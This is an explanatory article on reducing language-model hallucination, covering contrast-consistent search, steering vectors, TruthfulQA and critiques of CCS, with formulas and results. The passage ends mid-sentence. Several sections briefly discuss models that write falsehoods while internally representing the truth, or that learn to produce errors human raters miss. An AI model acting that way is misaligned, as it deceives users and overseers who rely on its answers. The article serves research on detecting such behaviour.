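# Steering language models away from hallucination, from contrast-consistent search to inference-time intervention

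## Hallucination, activations and attention heads

A hallucination is a statement from a language model that sounds plausible but is false, or that departs from a text the user supplied. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers usually try to reduce hallucination by training the model further, rewording the prompt or letting the model look things up. Another line of research uses the long lists of numbers that a model computes before producing each word. Researchers with access to the model can read these numbers and change them.

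An early paper, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a pattern in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, without using labelled examples. Another early paper, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), introduced the method of that name (ITI), which finds such patterns from labelled examples and shifts the activations towards the "true" side while the model answers.

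### Three kinds of hallucination

Falsehoods from a language model have different causes, and a cure for one need not touch another.

Language models sometimes repeat common misconceptions. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror. A mid-sized version answered that the mirror will shatter into a million pieces, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call the second answer an imitative falsehood, a false statement that has high likelihood given the model's training text. People often write down the superstition, so a model that predicts human text well will tend to reproduce it.

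In other cases the model lacks a fact and makes one up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from the others. According to the paper's analysis, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model trained only on that text should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing scores better.

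A model can also contradict a text in its prompt. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the article being summarized states that the agency approved it in 2019. Researchers call this an intrinsic hallucination. An extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the prompt neither supports nor refutes and that has no basis in the training data.

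Some researchers would not call all three hallucination. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use "hallucination" only for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the prompt, and "factuality" for correctness about the world. By their definition, the bad-luck answer is not a hallucination, since plenty of training text supports it. A true answer can be one if it contradicts the prompt. In their example, a document places the 2024 Olympics in Cape Town, and a model asked what the document says hallucinates if it answers "Paris".

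How far a hallucination can be corrected from inside the model depends on its cause. Training text that contains the mirror superstition very likely contains its debunking too, so the model may have a true answer that an intervention could bring out. No intervention can bring out a birthday that the model never stored, and the best result there is that it declines to answer. With the Ebola article, the right answer is in the prompt.

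### Tokens, layers and heads

The models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its only task is to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so the model runs once for each token of the answer.

The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The stream has hundreds of dimensions (numbers in the list) in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the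 scores into probabilities. An activation is any list of numbers that the model computes at one point along the way, whether in the stream or inside a layer.

A layer contains a feedforward network, which works on each token separately, and a set of attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between tokens. If the text so far is "The capital of France is", a head working on "is" might fetch information from the position of "France". The head computes a vector for each token so far, takes a weighted sum of those vectors, and writes the result into the current token's stream. The weights depend on how well the tokens match. Each head works in a much smaller space than the stream, often with 64 or 128 dimensions.

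Li and colleagues write the attention step of layer $l$, with $H$ heads, as

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h \,\mathrm{Att}_l^h\!\left(P_l^h x_l\right)$$

Here $x_l$ is the residual stream entering the layer. The matrix $P_l^h$ shrinks it to the size of head $h$, the operation $\mathrm{Att}_l^h$ brings in information from other tokens, and the matrix $Q_l^h$ expands the result back to full width so that the model can add it to the stream. The formula leaves out the feedforward network, which adds its own output afterwards. ITI modifies the head's activation $x_l^h$, which is the short vector that $\mathrm{Att}_l^h$ outputs before $Q_l^h$ expands it.

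The sum sign carries most of the weight. The usual description of a transformer stacks the outputs of all the heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large matrix, which makes the heads look entangled. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into blocks, one per head, and the product falls apart into a sum with a separate term for each head:

$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^{1} \\ r^{2} \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} W_O^{1} & W_O^{2} & \cdots \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^{1} \\ r^{2} \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \sum_h W_O^{h}\, r^{h}$$

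The two descriptions are mathematically the same, but the second shows more clearly that adding a vector $v$ to the activation of one head changes the stream by exactly $Q_l^h v$ at that step and leaves the other heads in the layer unchanged. The effect on later layers is much harder to predict because they are not linear.

### Directions, probes and steering

An activation of 128 numbers is a point in a space of 128 dimensions. A direction in that space specifies how much to raise or lower each number relative to the others. Some directions seem to have a meaning. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) recount the classic example in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. It comes from an older technique that gave each word one fixed vector. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the one for "Madrid" and adding the one for "France" gives a vector close to the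 one for "Paris". The difference between Madrid and Spain thus behaves like a direction for "capital of". The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that models encode concepts in general this way. A truth direction, if there is one, would be a direction along which true and false statements differ.

The standard tool for finding such a direction is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes an activation as its input. For a head's activation $x$ it computes

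$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\langle \theta, x \rangle)$$

The probe multiplies each number in $x$ by a weight from the list $\theta$, adds up the products, and passes the total through the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The researcher runs many labelled statements through the model, collects the activations, and adjusts $\theta$ until $p$ is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The researcher then tests the probe on statements that weren't used to fit it. The points where $p$ is one half form a flat boundary between the two classes, and $\theta$ is the direction perpendicular to that boundary.

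Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe establishes a correlation between activations and labels, but gives no evidence that the model uses the information when it writes. The probe may also have learned the task by itself from its labels. One check is to fit the same kind of probe to randomized labels and see how accurate it is.

Steering goes beyond reading. It changes the activation during the run by adding a vector:

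$$h' = h + m v$$

where $h$ is the activation, $v$ a direction fixed in advance and $m$ a number that sets the strength. The trained weights of the model stay as they were. In fact, since $mv$ is the same for every input, the addition has the same effect as changing a bias, one of the constants that a layer adds anyway, as *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out. People sometimes say "steering" of clever prompts as well. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reserves the word for changes to activations, and that is the sense in which it applies to ITI.

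Steering can provide causal evidence, which a probe cannot. Ferrando and colleagues cite an experiment in which subtracting multiples of a "positive sentiment" direction from the residual stream made a model write negative text. However, in his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) notes that steering that works on average can have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on individual inputs. He found it least reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples separate poorly along the chosen direction.

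### Contrast pairs and contrast sets

Finding a truth direction requires activations from true and false texts that are otherwise as similar as possible. Burns and colleagues get them from yes-no questions. They write out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No". The two texts form a contrast pair, differing only in their last word and in whether they are true. We know that exactly one of them is true without checking which, so a computer can produce any number of contrast pairs without a human to label them. Any two mutually exclusive answers work, such as "Positive" and "Negative" for the tone of a film review.

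The similar term "contrast set" is used in testing language models and means something else. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to items from existing tests so that the right answer changed. One item pairs photographs with a true sentence saying that two chow dogs of similar colour and pose face each other in one image. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes the sentence false. A model that reached the original answer through a shortcut will often miss the change, and scores were up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals.

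A contrast set tests a model's outputs, and its makers must know the right answer to every item, whereas a contrast pair provides data for training a probe. The two literatures also define "consistency" differently. For Gardner and colleagues, a model is consistent if it gets every item in a contrast set right. In CCS, a probe is consistent if the probabilities it assigns to the two halves of a pair add up to one, which can happen even when it is wrong about both.

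### TruthfulQA

Li and colleagues developed ITI on TruthfulQA, the benchmark that includes the mirror question, and much of the evidence about the method consists of TruthfulQA scores. The benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and fiction. Lin and colleagues wrote all the questions to test for imitative falsehoods. They first wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tested them on the largest GPT-3 and removed those it consistently answered correctly, leaving 437. They then used that experience to write 380 more without testing them first.

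The benchmark applies a strict, literal standard of truth, under which "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" and "I don't know" count as truthful even if the model has stored the correct answer. Because a model could get a perfect score for truth by refusing every question, the benchmark also measures whether an answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty the question raised.

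TruthfulQA has two tracks. In the multiple-choice track, the model doesn't write an answer. Instead, the tester computes the probability the model assigns to each of several reference answers. In the version Li and colleagues use, the model gets the point if the truthful answer ranks first. Lin and her co-authors have since recommended a simpler version with one right and one wrong option, in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*.

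In the generation track, the model writes a full sentence, which someone has to mark. Human marking is expensive, so Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 on human verdicts to mark truthfulness. This "GPT-judge" agreed with people on 90 to 96% of answers from models it had not seen in training. A similar model marks informativeness. When Li and colleagues had people mark answers without knowing which model had written them, the automatic judges rated truthfulness slightly higher and informativeness slightly lower than the people did.

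The main figure on this track is the true\*informative score, the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. A model that always answers "No comment" scores zero, because all its answers are truthful but none are informative. The score can differ widely from the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. The best model in the original tests, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions. Only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative, and another 42% were informative but false, so its score would be 58% times 63%, or about 37%. The score exceeds the share of answers that are both truthful and informative whenever a model's false answers are informative more often than its true ones. The human who took the test was truthful on 94% of questions, and both truthful and informative on 87%.

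In 2021 the largest models generally did worse on TruthfulQA than small ones from the same family, as one would expect if they were simply better at imitating people. But by the time of *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the top scorers were often the most capable models.

The early result fits the suspicion behind both CCS and ITI that a model may hold a correct answer internally and still output a false one. Burns and colleagues argue that training can lead a model to represent truth because truth is a useful feature for many tasks. But the same training rewards text that resembles what people write, or that human raters approve of, and such text is not always true. Li and colleagues add that a model can give a wrong answer in one context and the right one in another. They also measured a wide gap between what probes could read from a model's activations and what the model wrote.

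## Contrast-consistent search: finding a truth direction without labels

An ordinary probe is trained on examples that people have labeled true or false. If the labelers share a misconception, the probe will learn to count it as true. Burns and colleagues expected this problem to grow as models take on harder work. People cannot reliably label claims they cannot check, and a model trained on their approval may learn to write errors they miss. Burns and colleagues argued that a bigger model would not solve this, because the fault lies in what training rewards, not in the model's ability. They therefore tried to answer questions from a model's activations alone, without human labels or the model's written answers.

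Instead of labels, Burns and colleagues used the fact that exactly one half of a contrast pair is true. If a model represents truth along some direction, the two halves should lie towards opposite ends of it. The researchers thought that few other features of a text would show this pattern. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction that shows it across hundreds of pairs at once.

### From questions to a probe

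The method starts by turning a set of questions $q_1, \dots, q_n$ into contrast pairs. In each pair, $x_i^+$ is the text with the first answer and $x_i^-$ is the text with the second, regardless of which answer is true. For the question "Is 22+59=237?", the text ending in "Yes" is $x_i^+$ even though it is false.

The researcher runs each text through the model and records the activation $\phi(x)$ at the last token, normally in the last layer. The two activations of a pair differ for two reasons: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one text is true and the other false. Only the second difference is of interest, but the first would satisfy the rule perfectly. A probe that gave 1 to every "Yes" text and 0 to every "No" text would never contradict itself. CCS therefore subtracts from each activation the average for its side:

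$$\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

Here $\mu^+$ is the average activation over the "Yes" texts and $\mu^-$ is the average over the "No" texts. Subtracting each group's average centres both groups at zero, which removes the average difference between them. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, but found this less important.

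The subtraction works cleanly only if each answer is right about half the time. Suppose "Yes" is right for every question. Then $\mu^+$ contains whatever the true statements have in common and $\mu^-$ whatever the false ones have in common, so subtracting them removes the difference CCS is looking for. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* makes this argument and tests it by skewing the answers in some of the original datasets. Performance dropped considerably once the split reached 20 to 80 on IMDb film reviews and about 10 to 90 on RTE, a test of whether one text implies another. Burns and colleagues had balanced all their datasets, which requires labels. In some uses the answers would be far from balanced, such as when asking whether each plan a model proposes would be catastrophic.

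CCS then fits a linear probe, with a constant $b$ added:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde{\phi}(x) + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and $\theta$ is the direction CCS searches for. CCS fits $\theta$ and $b$ by minimizing two losses that need no labels.

### The two losses

The consistency loss penalizes a pair whose probabilities do not add up to one:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[\,p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\,\right]^2$$

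A probe could avoid this penalty entirely by giving one half to everything. The confidence loss discourages that by penalizing pairs in which neither probability is close to zero:

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

The full loss is the sum of the two, averaged over all pairs:

$$L_{\text{CCS}}(\theta, b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(L_{\text{consistency}} + L_{\text{confidence}}\right)$$

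Some invented pairs show how it behaves.

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The pair with 0.9 and 0.2 is slightly inconsistent, since the probabilities add up to 1.1, but its total loss is low. The undecided pair is perfectly consistent, but its total loss is five times as high. The pair with 0.1 twice has almost no confidence loss, but it gives both answers a low probability, which makes its consistency loss, and therefore its total loss, high.

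The table also contains a quirk. As Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, point out, the confidence loss rewards probabilities near zero but not probabilities near one. If a probe had to give every text the same number, the cheapest choice would be 0.4 and not 0.5. Similarly, 0.1 and 0.8 are the mirror image of 0.9 and 0.2, with each number replaced by one minus itself, yet they cost less than half as much. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason to want this and use a symmetric version:

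$$L_{\text{confidence}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-),\, 1-p(x_i^+),\, 1-p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

With this version both pairs cost 0.02.

A computer lowers the average loss by changing $\theta$ and $b$ in small steps. The result depends on the random starting values, so Burns and colleagues ran the search ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. Choosing the run this way also requires no labels.

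Burns and colleagues added the confidence loss to rule out undecided probes, but it can also help CCS find the truth direction. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) ran CCS on Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, and blocked the undecided solution by other means, such as fixing the length of $\theta$. On statements about which country a city lies in, the consistency loss alone reached only 67% accuracy, compared with 98% for the confidence loss alone and 99% for full CCS. Schouten and Bloem explain that the confidence loss pulls $\theta$ towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, and in a good set of contrast pairs the difference between true and false is often one of these.

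To answer a question, CCS averages the two estimates that "Yes" is right:

$$\tilde{p}(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,p(x_i^+) + (1 - p(x_i^-))\,\right]$$

For 0.9 and 0.2 this gives 0.85. Anything above one half counts as one answer and anything below as the other.

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, show that this rule is simpler than it looks. The average exceeds one half exactly when $p(x_i^+)$ is larger than $p(x_i^-)$. Since the sigmoid always rises, that happens exactly when

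$$\theta^\top\left(\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) - \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-)\right) > 0$$

The constant $b$ cancels, so CCS classifies a pair using only the difference between its two activations. True and false statements therefore do not have to fall on opposite sides of a fixed boundary.

Fry and colleagues also advise against reading the probe's numbers as probabilities. They tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer. On a set of yes-no questions, the probe's numbers were much closer to 0 or 1 for the encoder's activations than for the decoder's. But the probe was right only 52% of the time with the encoder, compared with 98% with the decoder.

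### Which end is true

The last row of the table swaps the two probabilities from the first row. The loss is still 0.05, because both of its terms treat the two halves of a pair alike, but the average falls from 0.85 to 0.15 and the answer changes from "Yes" to "No". A probe that gets every question right can therefore have the same loss as one that gets every question wrong. CCS sorts questions into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group should be answered "Yes".

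Burns and colleagues settled this by using the labels to score each test set under both readings and reporting the higher accuracy. This uses very little information from the labels, only a single choice between two options for each test set. But it means that no result can fall below 50%, and that a direction unrelated to truth will tend to score a little above 50%.

Burns and colleagues also describe a way to identify the true group without labels. Suppose CCS puts "Cats are mammals" and "Paris is in Spain" into different groups. One must be true and the other false, so "Cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain" must be false. Whichever group CCS puts that sentence in is the false group. This requires a model that handles "and" correctly, and they suggested it only as possible in principle. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, later used such conjunctions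 to make CCS fully unsupervised.

A sign that is correct at the start of a conversation may become wrong later. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examined CCS probes that classified at least 90% of generic factual questions correctly with no preceding conversation. In longer conversations, these probes often did worse than chance on generic questions. A score below chance means that more false statements than true ones now fall at the end of the direction labelled "true".

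### Accuracy compared with the models' own answers

Burns and colleagues tested six models. Only GPT-J works like the models behind today's chatbots, processing text from left to right and predicting the next token. RoBERTa and DeBERTa process a whole text at once and were trained to fill in missing words. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 each have an encoder and a decoder.

The ten datasets cover review sentiment, article topics, whether one text implies another, whether a paragraph answers a question, the likely cause or effect of an event, story endings, the content of a passage, and physical common sense. Most require the model to judge a text it is given. Few of the questions resemble the mirror superstition or Adam Kalai's birthday, where the model has to answer from what it learned in training. Burns and colleagues drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), used 60% for training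 and 40% for testing, and phrased the questions in about nine ways per dataset.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* compares contrast-consistent search with the models' own zero-shot answers. In zero-shot prompting, the model is given the question without worked examples, and the answer it assigns the higher probability is taken as its choice. Many models favour one answer whatever the question, so a calibrated version moves the threshold until each answer is chosen half the time. The paper also fits a linear probe to the correct labels as a ceiling on performance.

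| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean of these five | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

The mean excludes T0 because its developers trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five models, CCS was on average four points more accurate than calibrated prompting, but without T5 the lead is under two points. CCS also depended less on how the researchers phrased the question. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for calibrated prompting. The probe trained with labels was 12.5 points more accurate than CCS, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed.

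Random directions are a stricter baseline for CCS than the 50% expected from guessing. Fry and colleagues used randomly chosen directions to classify contrast pairs from five datasets. Averaged over the activations of three models, these directions were 64% accurate, compared with 71% for CCS. Choosing the better of two signs probably explains part of the random directions' gain over 50%. Much of the rest may come from the contrast pairs, which are built so that truth is one of the few things that differ between two activations. On GPT-Neo, a left-to-right model like GPT-J, CCS scored 55% and the random directions 56%, although a probe trained with labels reached 76%.

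Burns and colleagues did have evidence that CCS finds something shared across datasets. They fitted the probe on one dataset and tested it on the others, including some with different answer words. A probe fitted on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly better than fitting a new probe for each dataset. A probe that had only learned that "Yes" is right more often than "No" could not have done this. They also found that a much simpler method, principal component analysis of the differences within pairs, averaged within about a percentage point of CCS.

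Another worry is that CCS might only recover the answer the model is about to give. "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tests this on a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. Each prompt contained an Amazon review with no words missing and had "positive" or "negative" in the middle, so the model's output at the last token should reveal little about the review. The outputs still gave the right sentiment 71.6% of the time, but CCS was right 93.7% of the time. At least in this case, the activations held information that was hard to get from the output.

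### Misleading prompts

For hallucination, the most interesting case is a model that writes a falsehood while its activations still represent the truth. Burns and colleagues tried to produce this case by starting the prompt with questions and absurd answers, such as that Abraham Lincoln was president of the United States in 1955 or that a telescope works using beams from the eye. A model that imitates this text should then answer the real question wrongly.

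With this prefix, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result best fits the idea of hidden knowledge, but the test was weak because the prefix did not mislead most of the models. T5's accuracy fell by less than three points, T0's and DeBERTa's fell by even less, and RoBERTa and GPT-J did slightly better with the prefix.

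It is also unclear whether UnifiedQA was imitating false statements. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar kind of prompt may have lowered the model's accuracy instead. CCS stayed accurate only on activations from the encoder. On activations from the decoder, which are closer to the output, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as the accuracy of the written answers. Burns and colleagues did not test models that lie deliberately, because they knew of no suitable test.

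### Later tests

On newer models, results have ranged from perfect to no better than guessing. Schouten and Bloem ran CCS on Llama-2-7b from 30 random starting points for each of nine datasets. Average accuracy at the answer token was 100% on simple comparisons, 99% on Spanish-English translations and 87% on IMDb reviews, but 59% on questions about causes and effects and 54% on RTE. For some datasets, accuracy depended heavily on the starting point. Individual probes scored from 49% to 90% on SNLI, which, like RTE, tests whether one text implies another.

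Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used CCS to classify TruthfulQA answers as true or false. It reached 63% accuracy, even with the best layer and the better sign. A Llama 3 model fine-tuned on the correct labels reached 92%. Their own method, which also uses no external labels, searches for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can easily predict from one another. Training the model on those labels reached 91%. Nearly all the information needed for this task could therefore be extracted from the model without human labels, but CCS recovered only a small part of it.

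### Reading without intervening

CCS can work only if the model's activations contain a direction that separates true statements from false ones. This requires the model to be able to judge whether a statement is true, and to do so while processing the text. Burns and colleagues write that it is not clear when both conditions hold. Someone must also supply the candidate answers. CCS could help choose between two proposed birthdays for a person, but it could not produce the right one if both were wrong.

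Burns and colleagues only read activations. They did not test whether adding $\theta$ to an activation would change the model's answer, so their results leave open whether the model relies on that direction when it writes. Li and colleagues raised this question about CCS and included steering with a CCS direction among their baselines for ITI.

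## Whether consistency picks out truth

The case for CCS is a short argument:

1. If a model represents whether a statement is true, that representation is consistent: a statement and its negation get opposite values.
2. Few of the other features a model represents are consistent in this way.
3. So a direction that is consistent across many contrast pairs probably tracks truth.

Critics have mostly accepted the first step and attacked the claim that other consistent features are rare. Collin Burns, the CCS paper's lead author, thought a language model might represent only a few "truth-like" features, so a little extra information would be enough to tell the model's own beliefs from the rest. Roger (2023) quotes and tests this hypothesis in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*.

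### Every way of sorting the questions fits the loss

Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, proved that a low CCS loss is compatible with any answers whatsoever. Let $h$ be a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It could be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. Now take the probe with

$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

Substituting these values into the two losses gives

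$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[h(q_i) - \big(1 - (1 - h(q_i))\big)\right]^2 = 0$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h(q_i),\, 1 - h(q_i)\}^2 = 0$$

The confidence loss is zero because one of $h(q_i)$ and $1 - h(q_i)$ is always zero. The probe's answer is

$$\tilde{p}(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[h(q_i) + 1 - (1 - h(q_i))\right] = h(q_i)$$

So this probe has a loss of zero, the lowest possible, and answers "Yes" to exactly the questions with an even number of letters. There are over a million ways to assign "Yes" or "No" to twenty questions, each with its own zero-loss probe, and only one gets every answer right.

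A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because the sigmoid only approaches those values. Farquhar and colleagues therefore proved a more general theorem. Take any probe $p$, however imperfect, and any rule $g$. Wherever the probe's answer already matches $g$, leave its two probabilities alone. Wherever it doesn't, replace each probability with one minus itself. In symbols,

$$p'(x_i^{\pm}) = p(x_i^{\pm}) \oplus \left[f_p(q_i) \oplus g(q_i)\right], \qquad a \oplus b = (1-a)\,b + (1-b)\,a$$

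where $f_p(q_i)$ is the original probe's answer, written as 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". The bracket equals 1 where the probe and the rule disagree. A pair scored 0.9 and 0.2 then becomes 0.1 and 0.8. The sum moves from 1.1 to 0.9, which is just as far from one, and the symmetric confidence loss doesn't change either. But the answer flips from "Yes" to "No". The new probe has the same loss as the old one and answers every question according to $g$.

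Both theorems concern which probes exist. They do not establish whether a linear probe could compute a given rule from the activations, or whether training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that the probe CCS finds depends on the prompt, the model and the search procedure, and that they know of no argument that these will favour truth. CCS may therefore still find truth in practice, but the consistency of its result would not be the reason to believe that it had.

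### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS training finds using Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and the IMDb film reviews from the original CCS experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt and fitted 50 CCS probes from different starting points. Without the extra word, the probes were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. With it, their accuracy fell to 50%, and a substantial number sorted the reviews perfectly by which word had been added.

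This is odd at first sight. Both halves of a contrast pair end in the same word, and CCS classifies a pair only by the difference between its halves, so the word should cancel. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain it by supposing that models also represent combinations of features. The change from "negative" to "positive" then looks slightly different in a prompt with "Banana" than in one with "Shed". Call these word-specific parts of the change $\Delta_B$ and $\Delta_S$, and let $T$ be the difference between true and false. After centring, the difference within a pair is roughly

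$$\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) - \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-) \approx \pm\, T \pm \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_B - \Delta_S\right)$$

The sign of $T$ depends on which answer is right, and the sign of the other term depends on which word the prompt contains. CCS can reach a low loss using either term, and it tends to use the larger one.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural distraction than ending prompts with "Banana". They told the model that Alice is an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough for Chinchilla and T5, but the researchers had to repeat it several times to get a similar effect in a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They note that the probes may instead be detecting only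 whether the answer repeats the word "positive" or "negative" from earlier in the prompt.

In the last variant, the task is to name the topic of a short text, and half of the texts are about companies. Alice never states an opinion on the text being classified, but the prompt contains worked examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, answers correctly except when the right answer is "company", which she refuses to say. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answers on the company texts, while doing well on the other topics. These probes differed from the accurate ones only in their random starting values.

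This experiment comes closest to testing the main worry, that a probe might track what some character would say instead of what is true. Its result is also the least robust of the three, because accuracy stayed high on the instruction-trained T5, and when Laurito and colleagues tried to reproduce the result on three other models, CCS remained accurate.

A prompt's wording can affect CCS even without a deliberate distraction. Laurito and colleagues tested the open model Mistral-7B on a set of true and false claims that includes common misconceptions. CCS was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 76% accurate with one that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. A probe trained with labels scored 81% with both prompts. The information was therefore available in both cases, and the professor prompt seems only to have made it easier for CCS to find.

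### Consistency or variance

These results make more sense if CCS mostly finds whatever differs most within the pairs. Farquhar and colleagues report that Scott Emmons saw signs of this in the original results. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most. It has no rule about probabilities, yet it had reached roughly 97 to 98% of the accuracy of CCS, so most of that accuracy seemed to come from the contrast pairs.

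PCA is not quite as ignorant of consistency as this suggests. For a given direction, let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of the two halves of a pair along it. Centring makes the average of each zero, so, as Laurito and colleagues show,

$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY]$$

The first two terms are large when both halves lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the variance when the halves lie on opposite sides of zero, which resembles consistency. PCA therefore selects for nearly the same properties as CCS, and does so for any feature that differs between the halves.

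Roger found another sign that consistency is not what makes the probes accurate. On questions not used in training, the CCS loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that answers 0.4 to everything. The probes often rated both halves of a pair as true, or both as false. They still tended to answer correctly, because they usually rated the correct half as more likely to be true.

The confidence loss pulls $\theta$ towards high-variance directions because a $\theta$ of fixed length can push probabilities towards 0 or 1 only along directions in which the activations are spread out. On IMDb, Schouten and Bloem compared the fitted directions with the direction of greatest variance using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Directions fitted with the confidence loss alone had an average similarity above 0.5. Those fitted with the consistency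 loss alone had almost no overlap with any of the high-variance directions.

The consistency loss has the opposite weakness. If activations barely vary along some direction, a probe on that direction gives every text a probability near one half, so every pair adds up to about one simply because of the low variance. Schouten and Bloem conclude that consistency should be judged relative to variance, meaning that the two halves of a pair should cancel along a direction where the activations otherwise differ a lot.

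This makes the problem simpler. Put the centred activations of the "Yes" texts in the rows of a matrix $X^+$ and those of the "No" texts in the rows of $X^-$, and let $C = X^+ + X^-$. The aim is a direction along which $C$ varies much less than the activations themselves do. One way to find it is to solve

$$\left[C^\top C - \left(X^{+\top}X^+ + X^{-\top}X^-\right)\right] v = \lambda v$$

Multiplying out $C^\top C$ cancels the terms in round brackets, which leaves

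$$\left(X^{+\top}X^- + X^{-\top}X^+\right) v = \lambda v$$

This is an eigenproblem, a standard type of equation that a computer can solve directly, without random starting points. If $v$ has length one, then

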